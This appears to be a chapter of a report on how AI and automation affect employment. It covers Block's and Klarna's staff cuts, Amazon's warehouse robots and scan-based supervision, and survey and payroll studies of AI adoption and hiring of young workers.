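Investors often judge such cuts by dividing gross profit by headcount. The table compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 profit figure comes from Digital Transactions' *Cash App And Square Are Key for Block* (2025), and the headcounts are the round numbers Dorsey gave in February.

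| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.66 billion | $3.24 billion |
| Employees | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Gross profit per employee | $266,000 | $540,000 |
| The same, after losses on loans and payments | $230,000 | $440,000 |

Block's gross profit per employee doubled, mostly because it had fewer employees. If Block had kept all 10,000 people and its gross profit had still grown by 22%, the figure would have been $324,000. Any staff cut of that size, whatever the reason, would have produced the rest of the rise to $540,000.

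Block's gross profit per employee was also rising before AI could explain it. Block made about $7.5 billion of gross profit in 2023, or roughly $580,000 for each of its 13,000 employees. In November 2025, three months before the large cut, it expected $10.24 billion for the year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). With just over 10,000 employees, that is about $1 million each. Block was therefore growing while it corrected its earlier over-hiring. At its investor day, Block (2025) credited much of its efficiency since 2022 to a reorganisation that grouped staff by function, such as engineering or design, instead of by product.

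Lending distorts the comparison further. A lender can double the size of its loans without doubling its staff, so gross profit per employee rises when the business shifts towards loans. Some borrowers don't repay, and Block counts those losses separately from gross profit. The losses rose 65.6% to $601.7 million, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). The increase of about $240 million equals roughly 40% of the growth in gross profit.

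Like revenue per employee, gross profit per employee also rises when contractors replace employees. This can matter a lot at a company like Klarna, where most of the people its assistant replaced worked for other firms. Gross profit itself may also change, depending on where the company records the cost of contractors in its accounts.

Damage from staff cuts can also take time to show. Customers keep using products that former employees built, and a missing specialist may matter only when something unusual breaks. Two or three good quarters are evidence that Block can run with 6,000 people for that long, but they don't establish that it can do so for years.

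### Whether AI was the real cause

Critics accuse companies of "AI washing" when they blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The accusation became common as layoffs increased. IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) reported that tech companies had cut more jobs by August 2026 than in all of 2025. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI supplied the technology for Klarna's assistant, said in February 2026 that some firms were AI washing, though he thought AI was displacing some workers too.

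Executives have an obvious motive to attribute staff cuts to AI, because it makes them appear ahead of competitors, whereas blaming overhiring means admitting a mistake. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public while it promoted its assistant. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports that Block has begun selling its AI tools to other companies as Builderlab and expects its first direct revenue from them in the fourth quarter. Block could therefore gain customers when Dorsey tells other businesses that they can copy it.

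Dorsey replies that Block was healthy and did not need an ordinary cut. After the February announcement, he conceded on X that the company had over-hired during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said he had corrected that in 2024. In its defence, Klarna can point to a working product that handles most of its chats, and it says it shrank mainly by not replacing people who left.

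Klarna has stronger evidence than Block for linking AI to particular tasks. Its assistant does work that people used to do, and the company noticed when the work got worse. But that evidence concerns customer service, most of which Klarna had outsourced, and does much less to explain why the company needs half as many engineers, marketers and lawyers.

AI clearly does real work at Block, but not enough, on the published figures, to account for the size of the cut. In April, Builderbot was making 15% of code changes almost by itself, while the company was removing 40% of its staff, many of whom did not write code. Spending on product development fell by only 11% in the year to the third quarter, according to 商傳媒. Dorsey was probably acting partly on what he expected AI to do next, and partly on a belief that Block did not need some of the work.

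Dorsey's point that Block wasn't in trouble is weak evidence against over-hiring, because strong profits make excess staff easier to tolerate. His claim to have solved the problem in 2024 is less convincing because Block cut another 931 jobs in 2025.

Block could largely settle whether AI explains its staff cuts by listing the main tasks of the 4,000 people who left and recording who or what does each one now. If software does most of them, Dorsey is right. If the remaining staff work longer hours, contractors have taken over, or nobody does the tasks any more, AI explains less of the reduction. Two companies can't show how common such cuts are. That would take evidence from thousands of firms.

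### Customers with frozen accounts

Court filings made public in October 2026 showed that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Block gave enough help to customers whose Cash App and Square accounts were frozen, according to Insider Monkey's *Block (XYZ) Grew Lending-Led Gross Profit 43%*. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it concerns the kind of work that companies most like to automate. Block cut jobs in customer and risk operations a month later.

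These complaints began more than a year before Block's February 2026 layoffs, so they can't be blamed on the layoffs. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), had already issued an order against Block that covered customers whose accounts the company had frozen for at least 14 days.

The older cases show what can go wrong when software makes a decision and customers can't reach anyone able to reverse it. *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (New York Attorney General, 2026) describes how Cash App automatically locked accounts with suspicious transactions. The locks were meant to protect people from fraud but often kept users from their own money for weeks. Block settled with 46 states for $45 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jack Dorsey's Block settles Cash App fraud claims with 46 states*), and the settlement requires it to maintain customer support.

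If software checks a million accounts and wrongly locks 0.1% of them, its error rate is excellent, but 1,000 people lose access to their money. If each case takes a person half an hour to fix, Block would need 500 hours of work, or about 12 people for a week. A company that looks only at the error rate could easily decide that it doesn't need those 12 people.

### Who decided, and who could have stopped it

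Siemiatkowski led Klarna's push into AI and later announced the return to human agents. His board and shareholders could have stopped him at either point. Customers also had some influence because they could pay in other ways, so poor service gave Klarna a commercial reason to change course.

Klarna's employees had less influence over the shrinking headcount, even though they were better organised than most tech workers. In 2023 Swedish unions threatened to strike and won a collective agreement from the company. But a hiring freeze gives a union little to fight, because nobody is dismissed and the people who would have filled the empty posts are not employees.

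Dorsey made the decision at Block. He runs the company, chairs its board, and holds shares with ten votes each. Directors could still have refused to support the plan or replaced him. Other investors had little reason to object, since the share price jumped after the announcement. Employees could complain or leave, but threatening to leave would have given them little leverage because the company was already trying to cut 4,000 people.

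Regulators have had more success in changing what Block does, but they have focused on how it treats customers and have not told it how many people to employ. The requirement to maintain customer support may limit job cuts in that department. Block has also disclosed a tentative deal to pay more than $760 million to end a US Justice Department investigation into claims that it ignored fraud on Cash App, according to Law360's *Block Seeks $764M Deal To End DOJ Cash App Fraud Probe*.

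Shareholders can also sue. The law firm Hach Rose Schirripa & Rehns (2026) announced a proposed $150 million settlement for Block in a case about oversight of the company. In such cases, shareholders typically sue directors or executives on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it properly. Like regulators' fines, these settlements usually come years after the decisions that led to them.

### What middle managers do

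Dorsey's complaint about the chain of command has some merit. If every manager supervises eight people, a company of 6,000 needs about four layers of managers between the chief executive and the most junior staff. If each layer passes on half of what the chief executive would want to know, only about 6% reaches the top. Managers also have reasons to leave out bad news, especially about their own decisions.

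An AI system that reads everyone's work could replace those four steps with one. It could detect that two teams are building the same thing, or notify an engineer of a decision another department made that morning.

A company with many managers has many chances to hear about a problem. Suppose five teams run into the same fault, and each team's manager independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If the company replaces these managers with a single AI system that recognises this kind of fault 90% of the time, the system is far more reliable than any one of them. But the company is more likely to miss the fault, because if the system overlooks it in one team, it will probably overlook it in all five.

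Managers also hear things that nobody writes down. An employee may tell a trusted boss that a project is failing, but won't say so in a channel that software reads and the chief executive can search. Making more of the company machine-readable could leave even more unwritten, because people write more carefully when they know who might read it.

Managers also change orders as they pass them down. A support manager told to halve the time spent on each frozen account can point out that staff will meet the target by closing unsolved cases. The manager might adjust the target, argue against it or quietly ignore it. This frustrates chief executives, and sometimes managers are only protecting their own position, but it gives several people a chance to catch a bad order before it affects customers. Software that turns the order into tasks for every team the same afternoon removes most of those chances,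 unless Block builds in a point where someone can object.

So Dorsey may gain control over what his staff do but depend on one system for what he knows, much as ClickUp's chief executive does. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, expects companies to put AI agents on their organisation charts and make workers responsible for training and deploying them. The agents will need to understand their goals, "and those may change", she says in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026). The employees who write down those goals and choose which problems the system reports to Dorsey would take over much of the middle managers' influence. There would be far fewer of these employees than there were middle managers, and their job titles might not show their authority.

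## Warehouse robots and software-directed workers at Amazon

Jack Dorsey wants software to do much of the coordinating that Block's managers used to do. Software in Amazon's warehouses has for years done part of a supervisor's job by telling workers what to do next and measuring how fast they do it. Robots have taken over much of the carrying and sorting.

### From Kiva to a million robots

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 for $775 million, according to Fortune (2025). Kiva's robots were low, wheeled platforms that slid under a set of shelves and carried it to a worker, so the worker no longer had to walk to the shelves. According to an early count by Amazon, it had robots in 26 of its 175 fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff store goods and pack orders. The company had added about 300,000 full-time jobs since 2012, and offered this as proof that robots weren't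 replacing people.

The table combines Amazon's rounded robot counts with its headcount, which comes from EcommerceBytes for 2024 and from Amazon's quarterly results for the later dates.

| | Robots | Employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | More than 750,000 | 1,551,000 | 2.1 at most |
| Mid-2025 | 1,000,000 | 1,546,000 | 1.5 |
| June 2026 | More than 1,000,000 | 1,595,000 | 1.6 at most |

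The ratio seems to stall after 2025 only because Amazon hasn't published a more precise count. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote of "over one million robots" in Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, guesses that there may be 1.5 million, which would be nearly one for each employee. The employee headcount includes office staff but leaves out temporary workers and the contractors who drive most of the delivery vans.

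Amazon's robots mostly do one task each, so a million of them can't replace a million workers. BTW Media points out that most of them move shelves or packages around buildings designed for robots. These robots save workers a lot of walking, but they can't pack a box or clear a jammed conveyor.

The total is also a poor measure of the robots that matter most for jobs. Amazon once described its fleet as more than 750,000 mobile robots and "thousands" of other systems, including the robotic arms that sort and pick. GeekWire reported in August 2026 that Amazon planned to more than double its number of arms that year. If Amazon had 10,000 arms, doubling them would add only 1% to a fleet of a million, even though arms can take over work that still employs a great many people.

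### One order through the Shreveport warehouse

Amazon opened a warehouse with its most automated design in Shreveport, Louisiana, in late 2024, and expected it to employ 2,500 people when fully staffed. Employees put items into a storage system that holds more than 30 million of them. When a customer orders an item, a mobile robot brings its container to a workstation, where in many cases a person picks it out without having to bend or reach overhead. For some products, a robotic arm called Sparrow picks the item instead and drops it into a box that goes to employees before packing.

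According to Amazon's description of the site, machines do most of the work from there. One measures the order and seals a paper bag around it. An arm called Robin lifts the package from a conveyor onto a wheeled robot, which carries it across the building. Another arm, Cardinal, reads the label and puts the package in a cart. Proteus, a robot that can travel safely among people, takes the cart to the loading dock. In June 2026 Amazon introduced a version of Proteus that takes instructions in plain language (Dent, 2026, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*).

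People still load trucks and deal with breakdowns at Amazon's robotic warehouses. A reporter's tour of one near Nashville started late because staff had to fix a robot (Fortune, 2024). Packages then go to delivery stations, where GeekWire found that workers often still sort them and load them into bags by hand. A leaked plan called Project Tetromino describes fully automated delivery stations, but Amazon says the details are inaccurate and don't reflect its current plans.

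Robots also create repair work. Shreveport needs 30% more people in maintenance, reliability and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. These departments are small, so the increase adds few jobs. If an older warehouse had 2,400 people handling goods and 100 maintaining equipment, for example, a 30% rise would add 30 technicians. Amazon expects its new designs to raise productivity by 25%, so the same volume of goods would need 20% fewer handlers, a reduction of 480.

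### Why picking came late

Moving a shelf is easy to automate because every shelf has the same base and the floor has markers for the robot to follow. Packages are harder, but they have flat surfaces that a suction cup can grip. Picking is harder still because the robot has to find one product in a crowded bin and pull it out without damaging or dislodging the others, and the product could be a glass jar or a loose T-shirt. A camera can't show how firmly an item is stuck, so Amazon gave its Vulcan robot touch sensors.

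Vulcan still needs a lot of help. In a trial that BTW Media describes, it succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to pull out an item. But it completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received (71.5%), because its software deferred some and others failed along the way. At that rate, it would complete about 37% of three-item orders without help, if success on one item didn't affect the next. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon uses Vulcan only for the top and bottom shelves, which are the most awkward for people to reach.

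In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms at one workstation. By February 2026 the company had stopped using it but kept the underlying technology, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

### The plan to avoid hiring

The same month, *The New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team set out how many people the company could avoid hiring. The team expected Amazon to need 160,000 fewer new US employees by 2027 and to save about 30 cents on each item, according to Fortune (2025). Its eventual goal was to automate 75% of operations. That is far more ambitious than having robots assist with about 75% of deliveries, which Amazon says they already do, because a delivery can count as assisted if a robot carried the shelf and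 people did everything else.

Amazon expected to sell twice as many products by 2033 without raising its headcount, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization*. Amazon would avoid more than 600,000 US hires by then, according to the *Times*. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the task model, predicted that other companies would copy Amazon once it worked out how to do this profitably, according to DesignRush's *Amazon Bets on a Robotic Future*.

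Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and gave the view of one team. Its chief roboticist, Tye Brady, had earlier told Fortune that a warehouse with 1,000 employees would still have at least 1,000 as robots spread, because faster work brings in more orders. This could be true of a single warehouse. If productivity rose by 25%, the warehouse would keep all its staff if orders also rose by 25%, which takes about a year and seven months at 15% annual growth. But Amazon would then open fewer new warehouses, and the people it would have hired there would not get those jobs.

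The results so far fit both accounts. Amazon sold 15% more units in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with 1% more employees. If its headcount had grown in line with units, it would have employed about 220,000 more people. Robots can't explain the whole gap, because the units include digital products, the headcount includes office workers, and contractors may be doing more of the work. Amazon's spending on fulfilment rose by 11%, so its fulfilment cost per unit fell by only about 3.5%. By June, its workforce was also 3% larger than a year earlier.

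D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon also planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the US for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000. This is consistent with the plan, because a robot bought for the December rush may stand idle for much of the year, while Amazon pays seasonal workers only for the season. Automation could therefore reduce permanent jobs well before it reduces temporary ones.

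Amazon has laid off office staff, cutting about 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. CEO Andy Jassy said the first round was "not even really AI-driven", at least for now, and blamed layers of bureaucracy, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*. But in June 2025 he had told staff that he expected AI to shrink the office workforce over the next few years.

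### Software that does a supervisor's work

Warehouse workers scan almost every item they handle. Each scan records who did what and when, so software can count the items a person handles in an hour and detect gaps between scans, which Amazon has called "time off task". The software also assigns the next item and can flag a slow worker for a warning. It therefore automates the supervisor's tasks rather than the worker's.

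In 2019 *The Verge* published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that issued warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, though supervisors could override it. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. In 2021 the company said it would average workers' time off task over a longer period, so that one bad day would count for less.

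Amazon says it has no fixed quotas and judges people partly against colleagues doing similar work. That can be more demanding than a fixed target, because the standard rises when everyone speeds up, even if no manager decides to raise it. Suppose software flags the slowest five of 100 workers each week. If all 100 speed up by 10%, it still flags five, and some of them may now be working faster than the average worker was before.

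A 2019 report co-written by Beth Gutelius, a researcher at the University of Illinois, found that such software could contribute to stagnant wages, higher turnover and worse jobs because it allows close control of workers' behaviour, according to Fortune (2019). Amazon has since begun automating warehouse managers' decisions as well. Project Eluna, an AI system it announced alongside Blue Jay, advises managers on matters such as where to move staff to prevent a bottleneck.

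This gives managers effective control, but the records can mislead them. When a worker stops scanning to help a new colleague or wipe up a spill, the software records only a gap, so workers who know this have a reason to leave the spill.

### Injuries and the pace of work

Robots remove some of the most tiring work. People in Amazon warehouses without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law. But walking also rests the arms and back. Suppose a picker spends 40 minutes of each hour walking and the other 20 handling 100 items. If robots bring the shelves to the picker, the same person has time to handle 300 items an hour, which means three times as much reaching and twisting.

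In 2019 the investigative outlet Reveal examined injury records from 28 Amazon warehouses and found more injuries at those with robots. The comparison was limited because robotic warehouses also tended to be newer and busier. Amazon's figures for 2022 show the opposite, with 15% fewer recorded injuries per hour worked at robotic sites. A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran helps explain the disagreement. They found about 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more minor ones. Robots may prevent falls and heavy lifting while a faster pace causes strains.

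A US Senate inquiry led by Bernie Sanders concluded in December 2024 that Amazon's own researchers had linked speed to injuries and that the company had rejected their proposals to limit the pace. Amazon said the research was flawed, that a later internal review had found no such link, and that its injury rates had fallen since 2019. Amazon also promotes an MIT-led survey in which 60% of employees who had used robots and AI expected them to improve their safety, careers and productivity, but these expectations don't show how many people get hurt.

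California was the first state to regulate warehouse quotas. Since 2022, large employers there have had to tell workers about any quota in writing. They can't discipline workers for missing a quota that leaves no time for meals, rest or the toilet. Workers can also request 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

None of these laws sets a maximum speed. They are hard to apply to a target that depends on how fast other people work, because there may be no number to disclose. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas. France's data protection regulator fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023, partly for tracking gaps of as little as a minute between scans. Amazon defended this tracking as standard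 practice in the industry.

### Who can still stop a warehouse

A strike works if the company can't do without the strikers or move their work elsewhere. Amazon can often move it to other warehouses. Suppose ten warehouses serve a region and each runs at 85% of capacity. If workers close one, the other nine can handle every order by running at 94%. If they close two, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so orders would start to pile up. A union that organises one warehouse at a time therefore gains very little leverage until it has organised several.

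German unions have struck at Amazon warehouses repeatedly since 2013, and the company has sent customer orders to other sites, including some in Poland. In June 2015, during a German strike, workers in Poznań deliberately worked slowly to protest against longer shifts. Software makes such a slowdown easier to detect and punish. But a system that compares workers with each other is less effective if they all slow down together, because the average falls too.

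In the US, workers at a Staten Island warehouse voted to form a union in 2022, and Amazon challenged the result. The Teamsters union led strikes at several other sites, mostly delivery stations, just before Christmas 2024, and Amazon said its deliveries were unaffected. Delivery stations are still a sensible target for strikes, because they rely on manual work and each serves a local area that a distant station can't easily take over. Automating them would save on labour and weaken one of the union's better bargaining positions.

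Automation could also give a few workers more power. In a highly robotic warehouse, a walkout by a few dozen technicians might stop more work than one by hundreds of packers. Scarce professional staff in other industries could gain similar power. But technicians at Shreveport earn an average of $24.45 an hour, according to DesignRush, only slightly more than the average of about $23 that Amazon reports for its US warehouse and transport staff. Their power doesn't seem to have raised their pay much yet, perhaps because Amazon trains so many technicians. More than 5,000 employees have completed its robot maintenance apprenticeship since 2019.

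The Teamsters want Amazon to negotiate over pay, safety and the pace of work, and to accept responsibility for drivers who work for its delivery contractors. The union argues that without a contract, workers have no say over software that can cost them their jobs. Amazon says it already offers good pay, benefits and training, and prefers to deal with employees directly. It also considers the drivers to be the contractors' employees.

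Amazon can also close a site. In January 2025, less than a year after staff at one of its Quebec warehouses unionised, it announced that it would close all seven of its warehouses in the province, which had about 1,700 permanent employees. Amazon said it was returning to local contractors to save money, while the union called the closures retaliation.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have had more success. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they won a contract that keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Shipping companies can't easily route containers around dozens of ports striking at once, and the dockworkers negotiated while employers still needed thousands of them. Amazon still needs people to pick most items, so its workers could in principle do the same. But they would have to organise across many warehouses before robots like Vulcan can do most of the picking.

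## What surveys and payrolls of thousands of companies show

Amazon, Anthropic, Block and Klarna attract attention partly because they are unusual. All four are technology companies, and three of their chief executives often talk to investors about AI. Studies of thousands of firms can show whether other companies are changing in the same way, although none of these studies records who or what does each task.

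### How many companies use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. Until autumn 2025, the US Census Bureau regularly asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods and services, and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose to nearly 20%, as Yu, Fleming and colleagues explain in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). Surveys of executives give figures of around 70%, partly because the Census Bureau gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank.

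Any of these figures can group a firm that has a few chatbot subscriptions with one whose AI agents run its customer service. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in companies and found only four that recorded what the firms used it for.

Yu and colleagues tried to measure how deeply companies use AI. They extracted the passages about AI from the annual reports of 510 large US companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2016 and 2025. The law prohibits materially false statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration. An AI model then scored each company for each year from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business).

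In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. The combined share was 21%, up from 5% in 2022. Technology firms made up two-thirds of the companies with the top score.

The researchers also compared scores with financial results. Profit margins followed a "J-curve", dipping at companies in the early stages of adoption and rising at those that used AI most deeply. But they found no link between AI use and revenue per employee. Block's gross profit per employee doubled in a year, but nothing similar had happened across large companies by 2025.

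These are correlations, and the scores depend on what companies choose to write about. A firm that has automated its accounts department without publicizing it may score 1, while one that calls AI central to its strategy is likely to score 5.

### What happened to headcount

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 90% reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. Another version of the paper's summary gives both figures as "over 80%", so news reports of the same survey can differ. In August 2026, Tangermann's *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (2026) presented the survey as fresh evidence that AI was failing.

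The executives surveyed for NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* answered between November 2025 and January 2026, earlier than the headline suggested. They were looking back over three years in which most companies had only chatbots.

The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, or seven people in a company of 1,000. They also expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. In terms of the task model, they thought displacement would slightly outweigh the extra demand for workers. About 5% of firms expected to lose more than 5% of their jobs. Employees instead expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

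Another widely reported finding, that heavy users of AI had increased employment by about 10%, seems to point the other way (Hale, 2026, *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*). The finding comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who work for the payments company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. They matched 21,559 US firms' payments with job histories from online professional profiles, covering January 2021 to February 2026.

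A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers ranked adopters by their AI spending per employee in those months and classed the top third as heavy adopters. They compared each firm with others in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later would. Companies that never bought AI would have been a poor comparison because adopters were already growing faster.

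Over the two years after adoption, heavy adopters' headcount averaged 10.2% higher than the comparison implied, and their entry-level headcount averaged 12% higher. Lighter adopters showed no significant change. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports the 10% figure for AI adopters in general, but the paper gives it only for heavy adopters, who make up 1,664 of the 5,633 adopters.

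Even the heavy adopters spent an average of only $34 a month per employee in their first three months, about 0.3% of average pay at those firms. That is roughly the price of one chatbot subscription, and a company can spend that much on AI while automating very little.

The heavy adopters were also small, averaging 27 employees, so a 10.2% rise means fewer than three more people at the average firm. If firms of every size grew by the same percentage, the 1,664 firms together gained about 4,500 jobs, while Block alone announced more than 4,000 job cuts in one day.

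AI probably didn't cause all of this growth. Venture capital firms had invested in 34% of adopters, compared with under 10% of the companies that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may spend it on both AI and new staff in the same month, and comparing it with firms that adopt later doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the funding. Heavy adopters also differed significantly from the comparison group in three of the 11 months before adoption that the researchers checked, when chance alone would usually produce one such difference or none.

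The estimated effect also rises from almost nothing at adoption to about 32% after 18 months. Kharazian and colleagues plausibly suggest that firms need time to learn how to use AI, but 32% is a large effect to attribute to spending that began at $34 a month. The study does make it unlikely that buying AI usually causes small, growing firms to shrink.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues found something similar in France, where employment and sales tended to rise at firms that adopted AI. Some uses of AI were linked to job growth and others to job losses. Their data ended in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. AI then mostly meant software that made predictions or recognised images and speech, so we can infer little about agents from these results.

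Counts of layoffs give a more alarming impression. Ellison (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which US companies attributed 87,714 job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026. Ellison calls this 22% of all layoffs, but the count covers only cuts that companies announce. US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so AI's share was probably closer to 1%. As with Klarna and Block, the companies also chose which reason to give. Till von Wachter, an economist at UCLA, told Fortune (2026) that AI's real role in layoffs has been "notoriously hard to pin" down.

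### What happened to tasks

AI can change a job substantially before anyone loses it. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, looked for such changes in face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% of workers used generative AI for their job, with national shares ranging from under 3% to about a quarter.

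The survey also asked whether new technology had added tasks to people's jobs or removed them. To test whether AI had this effect, Henseke compared similar occupations across countries where AI had spread to different degrees. If AI was changing accountants' work, for example, accountants should have reported more change in countries where more of them used it. Comparing AI users with other workers would be misleading, because people may take up AI in jobs that are already changing. Henseke's comparison between countries showed no clear effect on workers' tasks.

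A modest effect would have been hard to detect. In a Danish survey that Henseke cites, about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks as a result. If the same was true across Europe, where 12% of workers used AI, only about 1% of workers would have had new tasks because of it.

For the Danish survey, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard questioned 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, in late 2023 and again in 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't. In their 2025 paper they reported no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time, or a little over an hour a week, and mostly spent it on other work.

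### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence of change across the US economy concerns workers early in their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It ranks occupations by exposure (how much of their work AI could in principle do) and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths with workers of the same age in other jobs.

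Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and rose by about 10% in the other. This left employment in the exposed group 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other group (89 is 19% less than 110). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The change came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where they use it more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job losses from AI across the economy.

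Anthropic's economists found a similar pattern in a separate study in March 2026. Switzer reports that since ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 had been on average 14% less likely to find a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. But Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, one of those economists, also found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Both findings can be right because US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst isn't counted as an unemployed analyst.

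Critics have proposed several other causes for the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and made it more expensive for companies to expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

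Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss, because the jobs that AI can do can often be done from home. Employers may hire fewer beginners for these jobs because beginners are hard to train remotely. Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the economists Lambert and Schindler included both explanations in one analysis of hiring, the AI effect shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, so the question remains open.

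Gan's own study suggests that part of the pattern began long before ChatGPT. It separates execution (producing a first version of something) from evaluation (judging whether it is right). White-collar occupations with a lot of execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no shift in this trend after 2022. However, the link between AI exposure and slower growth was stronger after 2022 than during the pandemic. Gan found no effect specific to young workers, but the data couldn't show hiring, where the payroll study finds the change.

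Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They also acknowledge that when they adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on how they set up the analysis.

If AI is reducing junior employment, the fall should be largest at the firms that adopt it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found this pattern in the employment histories of about 65 million US workers. At firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. But Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 update of their Danish research found the same age pattern as in the US and no connection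 between that pattern and whether a firm encouraged AI use, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

The rise in entry-level jobs among Ramp's heavy adopters also conflicts with the American result, even though both studies used data from Revelio Labs. The studies probably cover different kinds of company, since a firm with 27 employees is less likely to advertise for an AI integrator. The Danish measure also has a weakness, because a firm that never encourages AI may still have staff who use it every day and therefore need less help from juniors.

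AI probably explains part of the 19% gap. The decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate, and managers at Anthropic gave AI as a reason the company now hires a much smaller share of juniors for technical jobs. But the Danish result and the evidence on remote work make it hard to attribute the whole gap to AI.

### Hiring less without laying people off

Anthropic's *Working with AI* shows how companies make these decisions. Its researchers held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including manufacturers, law firms, trucking companies and AI start-ups. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the percentages don't describe American business in general. The sample also did not include companies that had tried Claude and given up on it.

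In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating someone's job. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from companies that didn't replace people who resigned.

This seems hard to reconcile with the 90% of executives who reported no effect on employment. Anthropic's customers probably use AI more than most firms do, and Anthropic interviewed them after the survey. The wording may also matter. Suppose a company grew from 100 people to 110 but would have grown to 120 without AI. Its chief executive could honestly tell Anthropic that the company was hiring less and say in a survey that AI had not reduced employment.

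Some of the losses fell on people outside the companies. Nine of the 58 cut back on outsourced software development, customer service, legal work and the like, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). As at Klarna, these cuts don't reduce a company's own headcount, and when the contractors work abroad, the cuts don't appear in US payroll data either.

Most of the benefits went to employers. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased what the company produced, 19% cut costs and 7% helped employees directly. Only 1% gave people more rest. One executive found that staff were reluctant to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. Surveys of executives can miss automation like this, because executives can't report what their staff hide from them.

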